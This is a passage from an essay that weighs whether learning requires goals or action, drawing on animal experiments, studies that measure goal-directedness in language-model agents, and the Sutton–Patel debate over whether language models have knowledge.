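This design's strength is that it gives both kittens nearly the same visual experience. If the walking kittens had wandered around a room while the others sat in a box, they might have done better only because they had seen more. One important difference remained, which was that only the walking kitten could connect each change in what it saw with a step of its own that had caused it.

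The tests also measured how kittens use vision to guide their movements, so a kitten that failed might have seen the drop but not learned how to respond to it. The passengers passed the tests after about two days of moving freely in the light, so they could quickly acquire whatever they had lacked.

The passive kittens may also have been bored. Richard Walk and colleagues later reported that kittens that couldn't walk around but had toy cars to watch also learned to avoid the drop. If so, a kitten needs to pay attention to what it sees but doesn't always need to control it. Neither kitten in the carousel got a reward, so the experiment bears on whether learning needs action, not on whether it needs a goal.

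### Learning by watching others

Animals can also learn by watching others. In the 1980s Susan Mineka and Michael Cook worked with laboratory-raised rhesus monkeys that weren't afraid of snakes. After watching other monkeys react to snakes with terror, they became afraid too, although no snake had ever hurt them. Edited videos in which monkeys seemed just as frightened of flowers didn't make the watchers afraid of flowers, so the monkeys learned some fears much more readily than others.

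In 1965, Albert Bandura found something similar to latent learning in children. He showed them a film of an adult attacking an inflatable doll in unusual ways. Children who saw someone punish the adult at the end copied fewer of the attacks than the other children did. Bandura then offered all the children treats for reproducing what they had seen, and the difference between the groups disappeared. The punishment had affected what the children did, but apparently not what they had learned.

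In 1996 Jenny Saffran, Richard Aslin and Elissa Newport played eight-month-old babies two minutes of an invented language with no pauses between the words. Afterwards the babies could tell its words from other sequences of syllables, and their only clue was which syllables tended to follow which. *Helpless infants are learning a foundation model* (2024) proposes that much of a baby's long period of helplessness is for learning of this kind, without instruction, and that learning from feedback becomes more important later. This is still a theory, and babies are not entirely passive, because they can choose where to look.

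These experiments show that a learner can acquire knowledge from events that it didn't cause and that brought it no reward. They don't refute Sutton's view that imitation isn't one of the basic ways in which animals learn. The monkeys learned that snakes were dangerous, and the babies learned which sounds went together, without having to copy a new movement. Bandura's children did copy, but they already had years of other learning to draw on.

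### Machines that choose their own data

A different argument for the importance of action is that learners who can act get better data. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that AI agents, which act for themselves, will learn better than "tools" that only answer questions, because a system that can choose actions can also choose which examples to study, how long to think about them and which experiments to run.

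Suppose a program has to find the temperature at which a wax melts, somewhere between 0 and 100 degrees. Each test shows only whether the wax melts at one temperature. If the program always tests the middle of the remaining range, ten tests narrow that range to about a tenth of a degree. Ten tests at random temperatures leave a range of about 17 degrees on average.

Gwern also gives a short proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can always choose to do nothing except answer questions, so it can match any tool, and beat it when actions help. Gwern notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to find out when acting is pointless. The proof compares the best possible systems of each kind, so it doesn't imply that a tool can't learn. Gwern calls reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch".

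The argument also uses a very broad idea of action. Gwern's examples include attention, the mechanism that lets a neural network give more weight to some parts of its input than to others. If attention counts as action, then a language model acts throughout pretraining, and the argument gives no reason to think that a system must affect its environment to learn.

The results of the ten wax tests would be just as useful to a second program that received them from the first. If the two programs started identical and processed the results the same way, they would finish with the same knowledge. Choosing the temperatures helps because it produces better data, but a learner can benefit from that data without choosing the temperatures itself.

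Action has a more specific advantage in learning about cause and effect. *Causality in the human niche* gives an example in which the students who spend the least time on problem sets tend to get the highest grades. This could happen because able students finish quickly, and more records of the same kind wouldn't show whether spending less time improves grades. Randomly assigning how long students work would help answer that question. But other people can also learn from the results, provided they know that the assignment was random, just as a doctor can learn from published drug trials.

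Programs can learn how to experiment from passive data. In 2023 Andrew Lampinen and colleagues trained a neural network to copy the recorded actions of an expert that intervened on a small system of variables to find out which affected which, then used what it found to reach a goal. When the network was free to intervene, it discovered and used causal links that had never appeared in its training data. It had learned this general strategy without acting, but it still had to act to find out about each new system. The expert did have goals, however, and they shaped the data the network learned from.

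*Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (Hu, Lian and colleagues, 2025) compared passive and active learning more directly. In its experiment, one language model taught mathematics to another. Passive students trained only on the teacher's solutions. Active students could ask one question about each solution and also trained on the teacher's reply.

The active students did better on all eight mathematics tests, and larger models generally gained more from asking questions. On one test, training raised the accuracy of a student with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) by 25.7% if it could ask questions and by 18.2% if it couldn't. On another test, the gains for a student with 1.5 billion parameters were 5.0% with questions and 3.8% without.

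But the active students also got more text to learn from, which might explain some or all of their advantage. A version of the kitten experiment could test this by giving each active student a partner that trained on the same solutions, questions and replies but hadn't asked any of the questions. If the partners did just as well, the extra text would explain the gain. If they did worse, it would suggest that students benefit from answers to their own questions, perhaps because those answers deal with what they find hard. The partner would have to be a different model, or the same model at another stage of training, because an exact copy would find the same things hard.

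To test whether learning requires a goal, an experimenter would have to vary the goal and keep the data the same. Two programs with the same starting knowledge and amount of computation could train on one record of somebody exploring a building. One would learn to predict what the explorer saw next, and the other would learn which actions led to a reward. The experimenter would then have to test both on a wide range of new tasks, because using only tasks that involved the old reward would favour the second program, and using only room descriptions would favour the first.

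The simulations by Menezes and colleagues don't meet this standard, because the agents that explored first had 50 more trials than the others. They show that unrewarded experience helps, but not that it helps as much as rewarded experience. Tolman and Honzik did better, since all their rats spent the same number of days in the maze. But the rats chose their own routes. Rats that expected food gradually stopped entering the blind alleys, while those that found none kept entering them and so saw more of the maze. This might be why the rats that got food only later ended up making slightly fewer mistakes.

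## Experiments measuring how far AI agents pursue goals

An experimenter who compares learners that have a goal with learners that don't has to tell them apart. A rat that hasn't eaten probably wants food, but a language model given a goal in its prompt may not pursue it. Several research groups have therefore tried to measure goal-directedness, the degree to which a system organises its behaviour around reaching a goal.

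### Comparing agents with devices

One approach turns Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of explanation for a system's behaviour. A device follows a rule that gives an output for each input, such as turning right whenever there is a wall ahead. An agent has a goal and usually takes the best available step towards it, but sometimes makes a mistake. Before seeing any behaviour, they treat the two kinds of explanation as equally likely. Afterwards, the probability that the system is an agent is

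P(agent) = A / (A + D)

A is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the agents under consideration, and D is the same average for devices.

A system can work like a device and still be easier to describe as an agent. One of the neural networks in the Go program AlphaGo turns each board position into a choice of move. Its full rule is a huge list of weights, but "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot of its behavior. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because wanting to reach the ground wouldn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is borderline, since its rule and its goal are about equally simple to state.

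Orseau and colleagues tested this by moving a triangle around a small simulated maze with four coloured balloons. The only goals they considered were reaching each of the balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured the device explanation by hundreds of millions to one. When it went straight to a balloon, they favoured the agent explanation by about 900 to 1. The odds also favoured the agent explanation when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because that balloon was hard to reach by accident.

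The result depends on which agents the observer considers. In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The observer judged it to be an agent if it allowed for agents that change their goals, and a device otherwise. It also judged following the walls to be a device's behaviour, but staying near a wall wasn't among the four goals it considered. Including that goal might have changed the result.

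### Predicting actions from a goal

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace this verdict with a score. They start with a utility function, which rates how good each outcome is, and predict how a system would behave if it pursued good outcomes with some degree of competence but was otherwise as random as possible. The score is the amount by which this prediction beats the guess that every action is equally likely. For a single decision, it is

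MEG = max over β of E[log p(a | s) − log(1/n)]

where p(a | s) is proportional to exp(β × U(s, a)).

- MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness.
- a is the action that the system takes in situation s, and n is the number of actions available.
- U(s, a) is the expected utility of that action.
- β is the assumed competence. At zero the predicted behaviour is random, and as β grows the best action becomes almost certain.
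- E is the average over what the system really does.

Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction also gives that move a probability of 0.8, which requires β to be log 2, or about 0.69. The score is then

(0.8 × log 0.8) + (0.2 × log 0.2) − log 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

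A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score for a choice between two actions, and one that chooses by coin toss scores zero. A mouse that goes away from the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, with a negative β. This makes some sense, because avoiding cheese that reliably is no more likely to be an accident than finding it. Anyone who objects to the result can give such scores a minus sign.

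Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score. A system always scores zero for an outcome it can't affect, which fits Sutton's view that a goal has to be something one can influence.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a simulated world where an agent had to reach a goal square without falling off a cliff. As they made the agent's moves more random, its score fell towards zero. They then enlarged the goal from one square to a region. The best policy's score for the true reward fell, because more policies now did well and success was weaker evidence that the agent was pursuing the goal. But the score stayed high when they searched for the utility function that best predicted the agent's moves. This was because the agent always went to the nearest part of the region, so the hypothesis that it wanted only those squares predicted its path better than the true reward did.

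The score also depends on which outcomes the examiner includes. Any system that follows a fixed rule gets the top score if the outcomes are its own actions, because one can say that it wants to do exactly what it does. Scoring a language model on how well it produces the text that it produces would therefore be pointless. A system could also get a low score while pursuing something that nobody thought to measure.

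### How much of its ability a model uses

A mouse with a blocked nose might want cheese as much as any other mouse but find it less often, and so get a lower score. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate wanting from being able. They define goal-directedness as the share of its relevant ability that a model uses when somebody gives it a goal:

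GD = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result)

The models worked in a simulated world with three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. In the information-gathering task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure the blocks any number of times, but each measurement was typically off by about 10%, so a careful builder would measure each block several times.

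To estimate how the model would perform at full ability, the experimenters first asked it only to measure the height of one block and recorded its error. They then simulated 10,000 attempts at the larger task. In each one, they took a set of true heights, added errors drawn from the model's record, picked the two blocks that seemed tallest, and recorded the true height of a tower made from them.

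There were three other tasks. In one, the model was given the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, which tested how much effort it would put into reasoning. In another, it also had to build the towers, while the environment sometimes replaced its move with a random one or interrupted it with a passage from Wikipedia. The last task combined all of this with measuring the blocks. The experimenters also tested each task's component skills separately, such as listing the possible arrangements or building a given pair of towers.

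Everitt and colleagues ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most scored below 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but seemed to fall a little short on the two tasks that involved measuring. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take multiple measurements, and then built a poor tower without taking any more.

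A weak model can score higher than a strong one. Suppose four blocks are 5, 6, 8 and 9 centimetres tall. Two blocks chosen at random make a tower of 14 centimetres on average, and the tallest tower two blocks can make is 17 centimetres.

| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Random result | 14.0 cm | 14.0 cm |
| Result at full ability | 15.5 cm | 17.0 cm |
| Actual result | 15.2 cm | 15.8 cm |
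| Goal-directedness | 1.2/1.5 = 0.8 | 1.8/3.0 = 0.6 |

A stronger model can build taller towers than a weaker one and still score lower if it uses less of its ability. In the experiment, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building towers to order, but they did no better than the other models when they also had to decide what to build, so they scored lower.

To check whether the models did worse on the larger tasks only because the conversations were longer, the experimenters led Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time in a single long conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they had to organise the work themselves, so length wasn't the whole explanation. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse.

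The measure assumes that models try harder on the small jobs than on the large ones. A model that always took a single careless measurement, even with nothing else to do, would seem to have little ability and to be using all of it. A low score is also hard to interpret, because developers may have trained the model to keep its answers short and finish promptly. If so, it could be pursuing that goal very effectively when it stops measuring early. Everitt and colleagues accept that they measure only pursuit of the goal in the prompt.

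The ranking of models was similar across the four tasks, which suggests that the scores reflect something fairly stable about each model. But all four tasks involved stacking a few blocks, and current models are much more capable than the ones tested.

### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

Everitt and colleagues left out reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, because these models kept inventing the environment's replies. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested several of them, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, in a different way. They gave a model the same problem at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

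error = bias² + variance

Hägele and colleagues call the share of a model's error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". Suppose the right answer to a sum is 10. A model that always answers 12 has a bias of 2 and no variance, so its mean squared error is 4 and its error-incoherence is 0. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half has no bias, because its mistakes cancel out, and a variance of 4. Its mean squared error is also 4, but its error-incoherence is 1.

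Hägele and colleagues found that AI models' mistakes became less consistent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions, across science questions, programming tasks and safety tests. Longer attempts at the same problem were also less consistent, so the difficulty of the problems alone doesn't explain the pattern. Larger models made more consistent mistakes than smaller models on easy questions, but not on the hardest ones. The researchers conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

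That conclusion is reasonable for failures in which a model seems to act erratically, but consistent mistakes don't imply a wrong goal. A model that has learned the wrong value for a physical constant will keep giving the same wrong answer even if its goal is to give the right one. As Hägele and colleagues say, bias can be defined only relative to a target, and they chose the targets.

### What happens inside the model

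A model that believes something false may pursue its goal sensibly and still fail. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for such cases by combining tests of a model's behaviour with measurements of its internal representations. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to navigate to a goal square on a grid given as text. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from completely open to mazes with only one route.

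The model chose an optimal move 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% of the time on the largest. Reflecting, rotating, or transposing a grid, or swapping its start and goal, made no significant difference. This is good evidence that the model was responding to the layout rather than to how the grid happened to look on the page.

The experimenters then added a key. When the model needed the key to open a door, it succeeded every time. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it closer to the key. On a grid with two equally short routes, it picked up a useless key in 67% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned from its training data that keys usually lead to progress in games.

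The researchers trained probes, which are small programs that predict a particular fact from a model's activations (the numbers it computes as it works). One probe identified what was in each square with about 70–75% accuracy. It usually placed the model and the goal close to their true positions but located walls less precisely. A simpler probe reached only 39% in the same setting, so the information was present but not easy to extract.

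The experimenters used the probe's output to draw a rough map of the grid as the model seemed to represent it. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 58% would have been right on this map. Arghal and colleagues take this as evidence that many failures came from an inaccurate representation of the grid and not from a lack of goal-directedness. Some of those moves were probably right on the map by luck. On an open grid, two of the four moves often bring the model closer to the goal, so a move has a good chance of being right on a slightly wrong map. The figure was 88% on grids with few walls and only 37% in mazes, as one would expect if luck played a part.

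Other probes could predict the model's next move 42% of the time before it reasoned about a grid and 66% of the time afterwards. The map was harder to read after the reasoning. The model seemed to replace a general picture of the grid with a decision about what to do next.

But a probe can find information that the model doesn't use. When Arghal and colleagues altered the model's activations, they could change its moves only by altering every layer of the network at once. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports a similar result from tests on three families of models. Changing information about future text where a probe had detected it didn't reliably change what the model wrote.

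Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed up with the same model in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*. They used probes to estimate where the model believed it was, and its past choices to estimate how much it valued each position. They then calculated how much value each move gave up compared with the best move given those beliefs. This gap fell from 0.467 when the model had to answer at once to 0.268 when it could reason first, even though the probes became much worse at locating the model. The 0.467 figure should be treated with caution, because the estimated values predicted only 29% of new moves made without reasoning, and guessing among four directions would get 25%.

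Their clearest result came from giving the model a grid together with part of its reasoning about a different decision. The model usually favoured the move that matched that reasoning. Edits to its activations mostly failed to produce the intended move. In three cases, the model correctly reported where a wall was and then walked into it.

Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, had more success changing a model's behavior by altering its internal activity. They asked a larger model, Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B, to write programs that did several small jobs in order, such as checking a list for palindromes. They found 122 attention heads, the components that draw information from earlier text, whose output seemed to identify the next job. Three tokens before the model started on a job, the researchers could use this output to produce a correct description of the job about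 90% of the time. When they copied the output from the model's run on a program in one language into its run on an unfinished program in another, the model usually wrote code for the same job in the second language.

As it worked, the model kept going back to the instructions and comparing them with the code it had written so far, and didn't seem to hold the job in memory. When the researchers redirected a wider set of 250 attention heads to a different list of instructions, the model did the job from that list about 94% of the time. Sen Sharma and colleagues say that whether this counts as having a goal depends on whether a goal must be a single state that persists until the job is done. That requirement seems too strict, since a shopper who keeps checking a list is still trying to buy what is on it.

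A more serious doubt is that these states may represent the next action rather than an outcome the model is trying to bring about. Writing the same check in two languages shows some ability to reach the same goal in different ways. But William James's frog also found a way around the jar that blocked it, while Sen Sharma and colleagues report that models of this size don't reliably keep to their goals when something gets in the way.

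### This cheese or any cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Their most important objection is that the same behaviour fits both broad and specific goals. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It might want to eat the cheese now, or to claim it and eat it later. We could keep adding such details forever, and the mouse's behaviour so far would fit many of the resulting goals equally well.

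Changing the situation can separate hypotheses that predict the same behavior. Suppose a mouse has only ever met cheddar and has always gone to it. The hypotheses that it wants cheddar, cheese or food all score 0.69 on MacDermott and colleagues' measure. If the mouse is then given cheddar on one side and Brie on the other, and goes to the cheddar every time, the cheddar hypothesis still scores 0.69. The other two score zero, because under them both sides are equally good, so they predict the mouse's choice no better than a coin toss. Arghal and colleagues did much the same when they removed the door, since with the door there, a model seeking keys and a model trying to get through the door would have behaved alike.

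Experiments like this can't settle every question about grain, because some further distinction always remains untested. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove a related result about beliefs. They imagine a medical AI that has learned exactly how well each of two treatments works. Doctors then want to use it for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two models of how the disease works would fit everything the AI has done so far but lead it to choose opposite treatments for the new patients, so the doctors can't predict its choice from its past behaviour. The paper also shows that in other cases past behaviour is enough to rule out some decisions. Observers may be able to narrow down an agent's goals in the same way without reaching a single answer.

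It may not matter if some of the uncertainty remains. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) gives the example of someone who arrives at work and realises that they have left their keycard at home. There may be no fact about whether they believe it is on the bed, in a coat pocket, or on a flat surface somewhere, but they certainly believe it isn't at the office. Similarly, there may be no fact about whether a mouse that has only ever come across cheddar wants cheddar or cheese, but it clearly doesn't want to stay where it is.

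This reply is more convincing about what a system wants than about how strongly the system pursues it. In the world with the cliff, narrowing the goal raised the agent's score even though its behaviour was exactly the same. Two researchers who describe the goal differently will therefore get different scores without either making a mistake. Comparing scores is unwise unless they come from the same description of the goal.

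Rajcic and Søgaard also object to looking for goals inside a model. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each to do one of two sorting tasks, and found that a probe couldn't tell from a network's weights which task the network had learned. They conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, since many arrangements of weights can serve the same goal. The test is weak because the two tasks differed only in the data to be sorted, and because on Butlin's theory networks that learn to sort examples in this way have no goals. Sen Sharma and colleagues read the activations of a single model while it worked, which is much easier than comparing the weights of many networks.

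Adding a second mouse creates another problem. Each mouse's best move may depend on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable. This is a good reason not to trust a measure designed for one agent when there are several, but not a reason to think that neither mouse wants the cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to treating these measures as useful tools, provided that researchers state their assumptions and apply them only where they fit.

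### Scores and the goal requirement

The block-stacking results show that having an ability is different from using it to pursue a goal. This is evidence against equating intelligence with goal pursuit, but not against the weaker claim that intelligence is an ability to achieve goals.

All of these measures need a candidate goal. Orseau and colleagues supplied four balloons as candidates, Everitt and colleagues wrote the goal into the prompt, and Hägele and colleagues scored answers against an answer key. MacDermott and colleagues can search for the goal that fits best, but only among outcomes they have listed. These measures don't support the strict goal requirement, because the researchers supply the candidate goals and the system may have a different goal or none.

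A system can also learn while scoring zero on MacDermott and colleagues' measure. The wandering agents in Richens and colleagues' experiment learned about their environment, but if they were equally likely to make any move, they would have scored zero for every possible outcome in it.

The agents might score highly on this measure if the examiner counted their predictions as actions and accuracy as the goal. But the image classifier AlexNet would also score highly for labelling pictures correctly. Its score can't show that Butlin is wrong to say AlexNet has no goals, because the measure treats a system as directed at a goal whenever that goal predicts its behaviour well.

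## What large language models show about learning from text

A language model at the end of pretraining is a good candidate for something that has learned a great deal without a goal. It has processed more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and on Butlin's theory it has no goal. Sutton agrees that predicting text doesn't give a model a goal, but he concludes that the model has no real knowledge either. He made this case to Patel in September 2025, and the argument has continued since.

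### Sutton's argument

Sutton made his points in conversation, so the order here is a reconstruction.

1. Nothing counts as knowledge unless there is some way to tell whether it is right.
2. A goal makes one thing the right thing to say or do. Without a goal, "there's one thing to say, another thing to say", and neither is right.
3. Predicting the next token isn't a goal, because the same tokens arrive whatever the model predicts.
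4. A system could also be right or wrong about what will happen next. But it has made a real prediction only if it changes when something else happens, and a language model in use doesn't change.
5. So a language model has nothing to be right about, and what it took from text isn't knowledge.

The fourth premise allows that a system can learn about the world without a goal to tell it which predictions were right. Sutton calls predicting what will happen, and then seeing what does, an "even simpler case" of having a standard of correctness, and this case doesn't involve a goal. He also told Patel that an agent's model of the world learns from everything the agent observes, and that reward is only a small part of that. His definition of intelligence still requires a goal, but his argument that language models lack knowledge of the world depends mostly on whether they predict anything about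 it.

Sutton thinks large language models predict only what a person would say, but people write down what happened. A chemist's notebook that describes mixing two liquids usually goes on to record whether the mixture changed colour, and a model that predicts the next line well has to get the colour right. The notebook records actions and their consequences, although the chemist took the actions, not the model. If the chemist was careless, the model will also learn to predict the chemist's mistakes. Predicting text differs from predicting the world in this way, and the same problem affects everyone who learns from books.

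### Surprise

Patel suggested that a model predicting the next token already makes a prediction and updates on the surprise. Sutton answered that the next token is what the model should say, not what the world does in response. This is true when someone is using the model, because each token is the model's own output. His answer is harder to defend for pretraining, where the next token comes from the text and the training procedure corrects the model after each prediction. The fourth premise therefore applies only once training has stopped.

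Even then, Sutton's requirement seems too strong. A printed tide table predicts high water at noon and is wrong if high water comes at two, though it can't learn from the mistake. A system can therefore make predictions without meeting the requirement, which is a better test of whether the system is still learning.

Whether a language model still learns while in use depends on what has to change for something to count as learning. Patel pointed out that a model working on a mathematics problem may write that its approach is wrong and start again. If you tell a model that your sister has moved to Lisbon, it can stop suggesting restaurants near her old flat. Researchers call this in-context learning. It doesn't change the model's weights, so the next conversation starts without the information unless other software has saved it. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*,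 Sutton dismissed this kind of adjustment because the weights never change. Javed, who founded the company Oak Lab with him, accepted that new context changes a model's state, and therefore its next prediction, but he didn't think this was enough.

Someone with severe amnesia might forget every conversation within an hour. During that hour they can still expect one thing, find another and change their mind, so it would be odd to say that they never predict anything. But it would be hard to train them for a new job, which is closer to what worries Sutton and Javed. Javed gives the example of people who lose their sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they learn to do it again by looking at their feet. It is hard to imagine anyone relearning to walk from a page of notes.

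Engineers could update a model's weights after every conversation, but this tends to damage what the model has already learned, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. According to Javed, the coding tool Cursor avoids this by pooling data from many users before each update. Sutton thinks engineers could solve the problem by letting some weights change much more slowly than others and continually adding new units with random weights. If he is right, models stop learning after training because of how engineers build them, not because they learned from text.

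### Imitation and reward

Patel's follow-up essay, *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, argues that imitation is a form of reinforcement learning with very short episodes. In each episode, the model guesses one token and gets a reward that depends on how good the guess was. Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, argues nearly the opposite, that supervised learning is at the core of systems as different as language models and game players. In some of these systems, the training procedure has to construct the right answers before it can correct the network. DQN, which plays Atari games, constructs them from its own estimates of future reward.

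Patel and Rothschild are right that the methods have a lot in common, but Patel's version doesn't show that a pretrained model has a goal. In an episode one token long, nothing the model does affects what it encounters later, so it fails Butlin's condition however we describe its feedback. Rothschild's version is a bigger problem for the claim that learning requires a goal. If the same kind of correction drives learning in both cases, then corrections can come from the next line of a text as well as from a goal.

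Sutton also told Patel that supervised learning doesn't happen in nature, since nobody shows a squirrel which muscles to move. Rothschild accepts this for literal supervised learning, but suggests that brains may turn the problems they meet into ones with right answers. Rothschild also warns that one can describe almost any learning as supervised if one tries hard enough. The interesting discovery is that so many problems could be learned in practice once engineers found a way to supply the answers.

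### The concession about mathematics

Patel's best example was a model that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and seemed to have the goal of solving the problems. Sutton agreed that such systems can be given the goal of finding a proof, but said that mathematics is different from the empirical world.

This concession is significant because developers now train most leading models on rewarded tasks, so the third premise no longer describes the finished models. Sutton can still argue that a goal in mathematics doesn't help a model learn about anything else, or that pretraining was the wrong place to start.

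Patel compares two programs that play Go to consider where learning should start. AlphaGo learned first from human games, while AlphaZero began with none. AlphaZero was better, but AlphaGo was already better than any person, so the human games can't have done it much harm. By 2026, Sutton and Javed seemed to object less to pretraining. Javed told Sequoia Capital that people can do as much pretraining as they like, provided the model keeps learning afterwards. Sutton called language models an amazing scientific breakthrough and put the capable use of language at "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence". That is hard to reconcile with his view that a system without goals isn't intelligent at all, unless the models' intelligence comes from post-training.

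### What prediction can find without a goal

Yann LeCun has argued for years that a system trained to predict can come to understand the structure of what it predicts. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he gives the example of planets that seem to go backwards across the sky. This makes sense once one treats the Earth as another planet going round the Sun, because the others will sometimes appear to reverse as the Earth overtakes them. He also cites the law PV = nRT, which gives the pressure of a gas from its volume, temperature and quantity, and ignores where each molecule is. LeCun thinks that finding what is useful for prediction and discarding what nobody can predict is at the root of science, and probably of intelligence.

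If so, something other than a goal can determine what a learner ignores. But accurate prediction isn't quite enough, because a network that learns its own description of the world can make prediction trivially easy by describing everything in the same way. LeCun calls this collapse. To prevent it, an engineer has to require the network's descriptions to keep as much information as possible while staying predictable, as LeCun does in his own systems.

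LeCun thinks that predicting text works because there are a limited number of words, so a model can give each one a probability, which it can't do for every possible frame of a video. He also wants a model that can predict what the world would be like after an imagined action, and he doubts that a language model alone can do this.

A 2022 experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues suggests that a model can learn about the world behind a list of symbols by learning to predict the list. They trained a small language model on records of Othello games, which gave only the sequence of moves. The model learned to continue a game with legal moves, though it had never been given the rules or a picture of the board. The researchers could work out what was on each of the 64 squares from the model's activations. When they altered the activations to represent a different position, the model's predictions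 changed to moves that were legal in that position. This showed that the model was using the information about the board. Most of the probes of GPT-OSS-20B could not establish whether that model used the information they detected.

The players in these records chose their moves at random from the legal ones, so neither they nor the model was trying to win. Most text, by contrast, comes from people who were trying to do something, and a language model could be said to borrow their goals. The model came to represent the board because the board determines which moves are legal. It also never made a move that changed a game it was learning from.

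Yildirim and Paul (2023) describe the experiment in *From task structures to world models*, but are cautious about extending it to ordinary language. The model needed more than a million games to learn a very small world, and each square had its own symbol, whereas English has no separate word for every place a cup might be. They also cite a study of how language models represent colours. The similarities between colours inside the models correlated at only about 0.2 with the similarities people see, although colour is a simple subject that people often write about.

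### Instrumental and worldly knowledge

Yildirim and Paul propose that language models have instrumental knowledge, which is the ability to do a wide range of tasks well enough that the answers are often relevant and approximately true. In their account, people have worldly knowledge, which uses a world model, meaning a representation with the same causal structure as the thing it represents.

When asked whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball, GPT-4 correctly chose the ball on the box ten times out of ten. When the words were changed to "sphere" and "cube", it gave the wrong answer eight times out of ten. The physics was the same in both questions, so a person who pictured the objects would have answered both the same way. A system that compared how plausible the phrases sounded might do well with the common words and badly with the rare ones. GPT-4 is now several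 generations old, so the example is more useful as a way to test current models than as evidence about them.

Neither instrumental nor worldly knowledge requires the model to want anything, since the tasks belong to whoever poses them. But Yildirim and Paul think tasks affect how much worldly knowledge a model acquires. A detailed simulation of the world takes a lot of computation, and a rough one is often good enough. Predicting whether spilled water will run left or right takes much less detail than predicting its exact path. They expect a model's knowledge of the world to reflect a balance between the resources needed to know more and the demands of the tasks that come up often in training. The training tasks then play much the same role as hunger did for the rat that could ignore the difference between two forks in a maze, without becoming the model's own goals.

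The two kinds of knowledge may be harder to separate as tasks become more varied. A translation program could perhaps work without any knowledge of balls and boxes. But it would be difficult to answer every question about balancing any two objects, however the question was worded, by comparing phrases, and a model of how objects balance might well be the shorter solution.

### Who manages the learning

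Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) make a different criticism of current systems in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*. They say that engineers have "outsourced" learning to human experts, who collect the data, choose the training method and decide when to switch to another. A model learns essentially nothing after its release. A child with a new toy, by contrast, decides when to switch between trying things at random, watching another child, following a parent's instructions and imagining what the toy could do.

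They propose a system with three parts.

- **System A** learns by observing. It predicts missing or future parts of what it receives, as a baby learns the sounds of its native language. Pretraining on text belongs here.
- **System B** learns by acting. It tries to reach a goal and adjusts its actions according to what happens, as a baby learns to walk.
- **System M** decides which kind of learning to do and what to learn from. It monitors signals such as uncertainty and prediction error, and connects or disconnects the other parts and a memory of past events.

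System A gives System B a compact description of the world and predictions to plan with, and B's actions give A better data. If A's predictions about the toy keep failing, for example, M could direct B to handle it more and then replay those attempts from memory so that A can learn from them. In the usual training of a language model, people do M's job by running a huge phase of A followed by a separate phase of B.

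This design is hard to start because each part depends on the others. Dupoux and colleagues take their solution from biology, where no animal starts with a random brain. They suggest an outer process, similar to evolution, that would set M's rules and the starting state of A and B. A and B would then learn during the system's life. They describe the design as a blueprint that still needs substantial work.

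The title of their paper overstates their argument. They count observation as one of two fundamental ways of learning, and observation has no goal in the sense that action does. They object that current systems don't learn autonomously, but a pupil whose school chooses every book and sets every exercise is still learning, even if the pupil couldn't manage without the school. M's rules would also come from outside the learner, since evolution or an engineer would fix them in advance.

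AI now does some of the managing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents working alone succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs and 35% of those that involve launching them, though people remain central to the research. The agents are helping to train other models while their own weights stay fixed, so this isn't System M. But it does mean that humans don't have to do all the management Dupoux and colleagues describe.

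### Results up to December 2026

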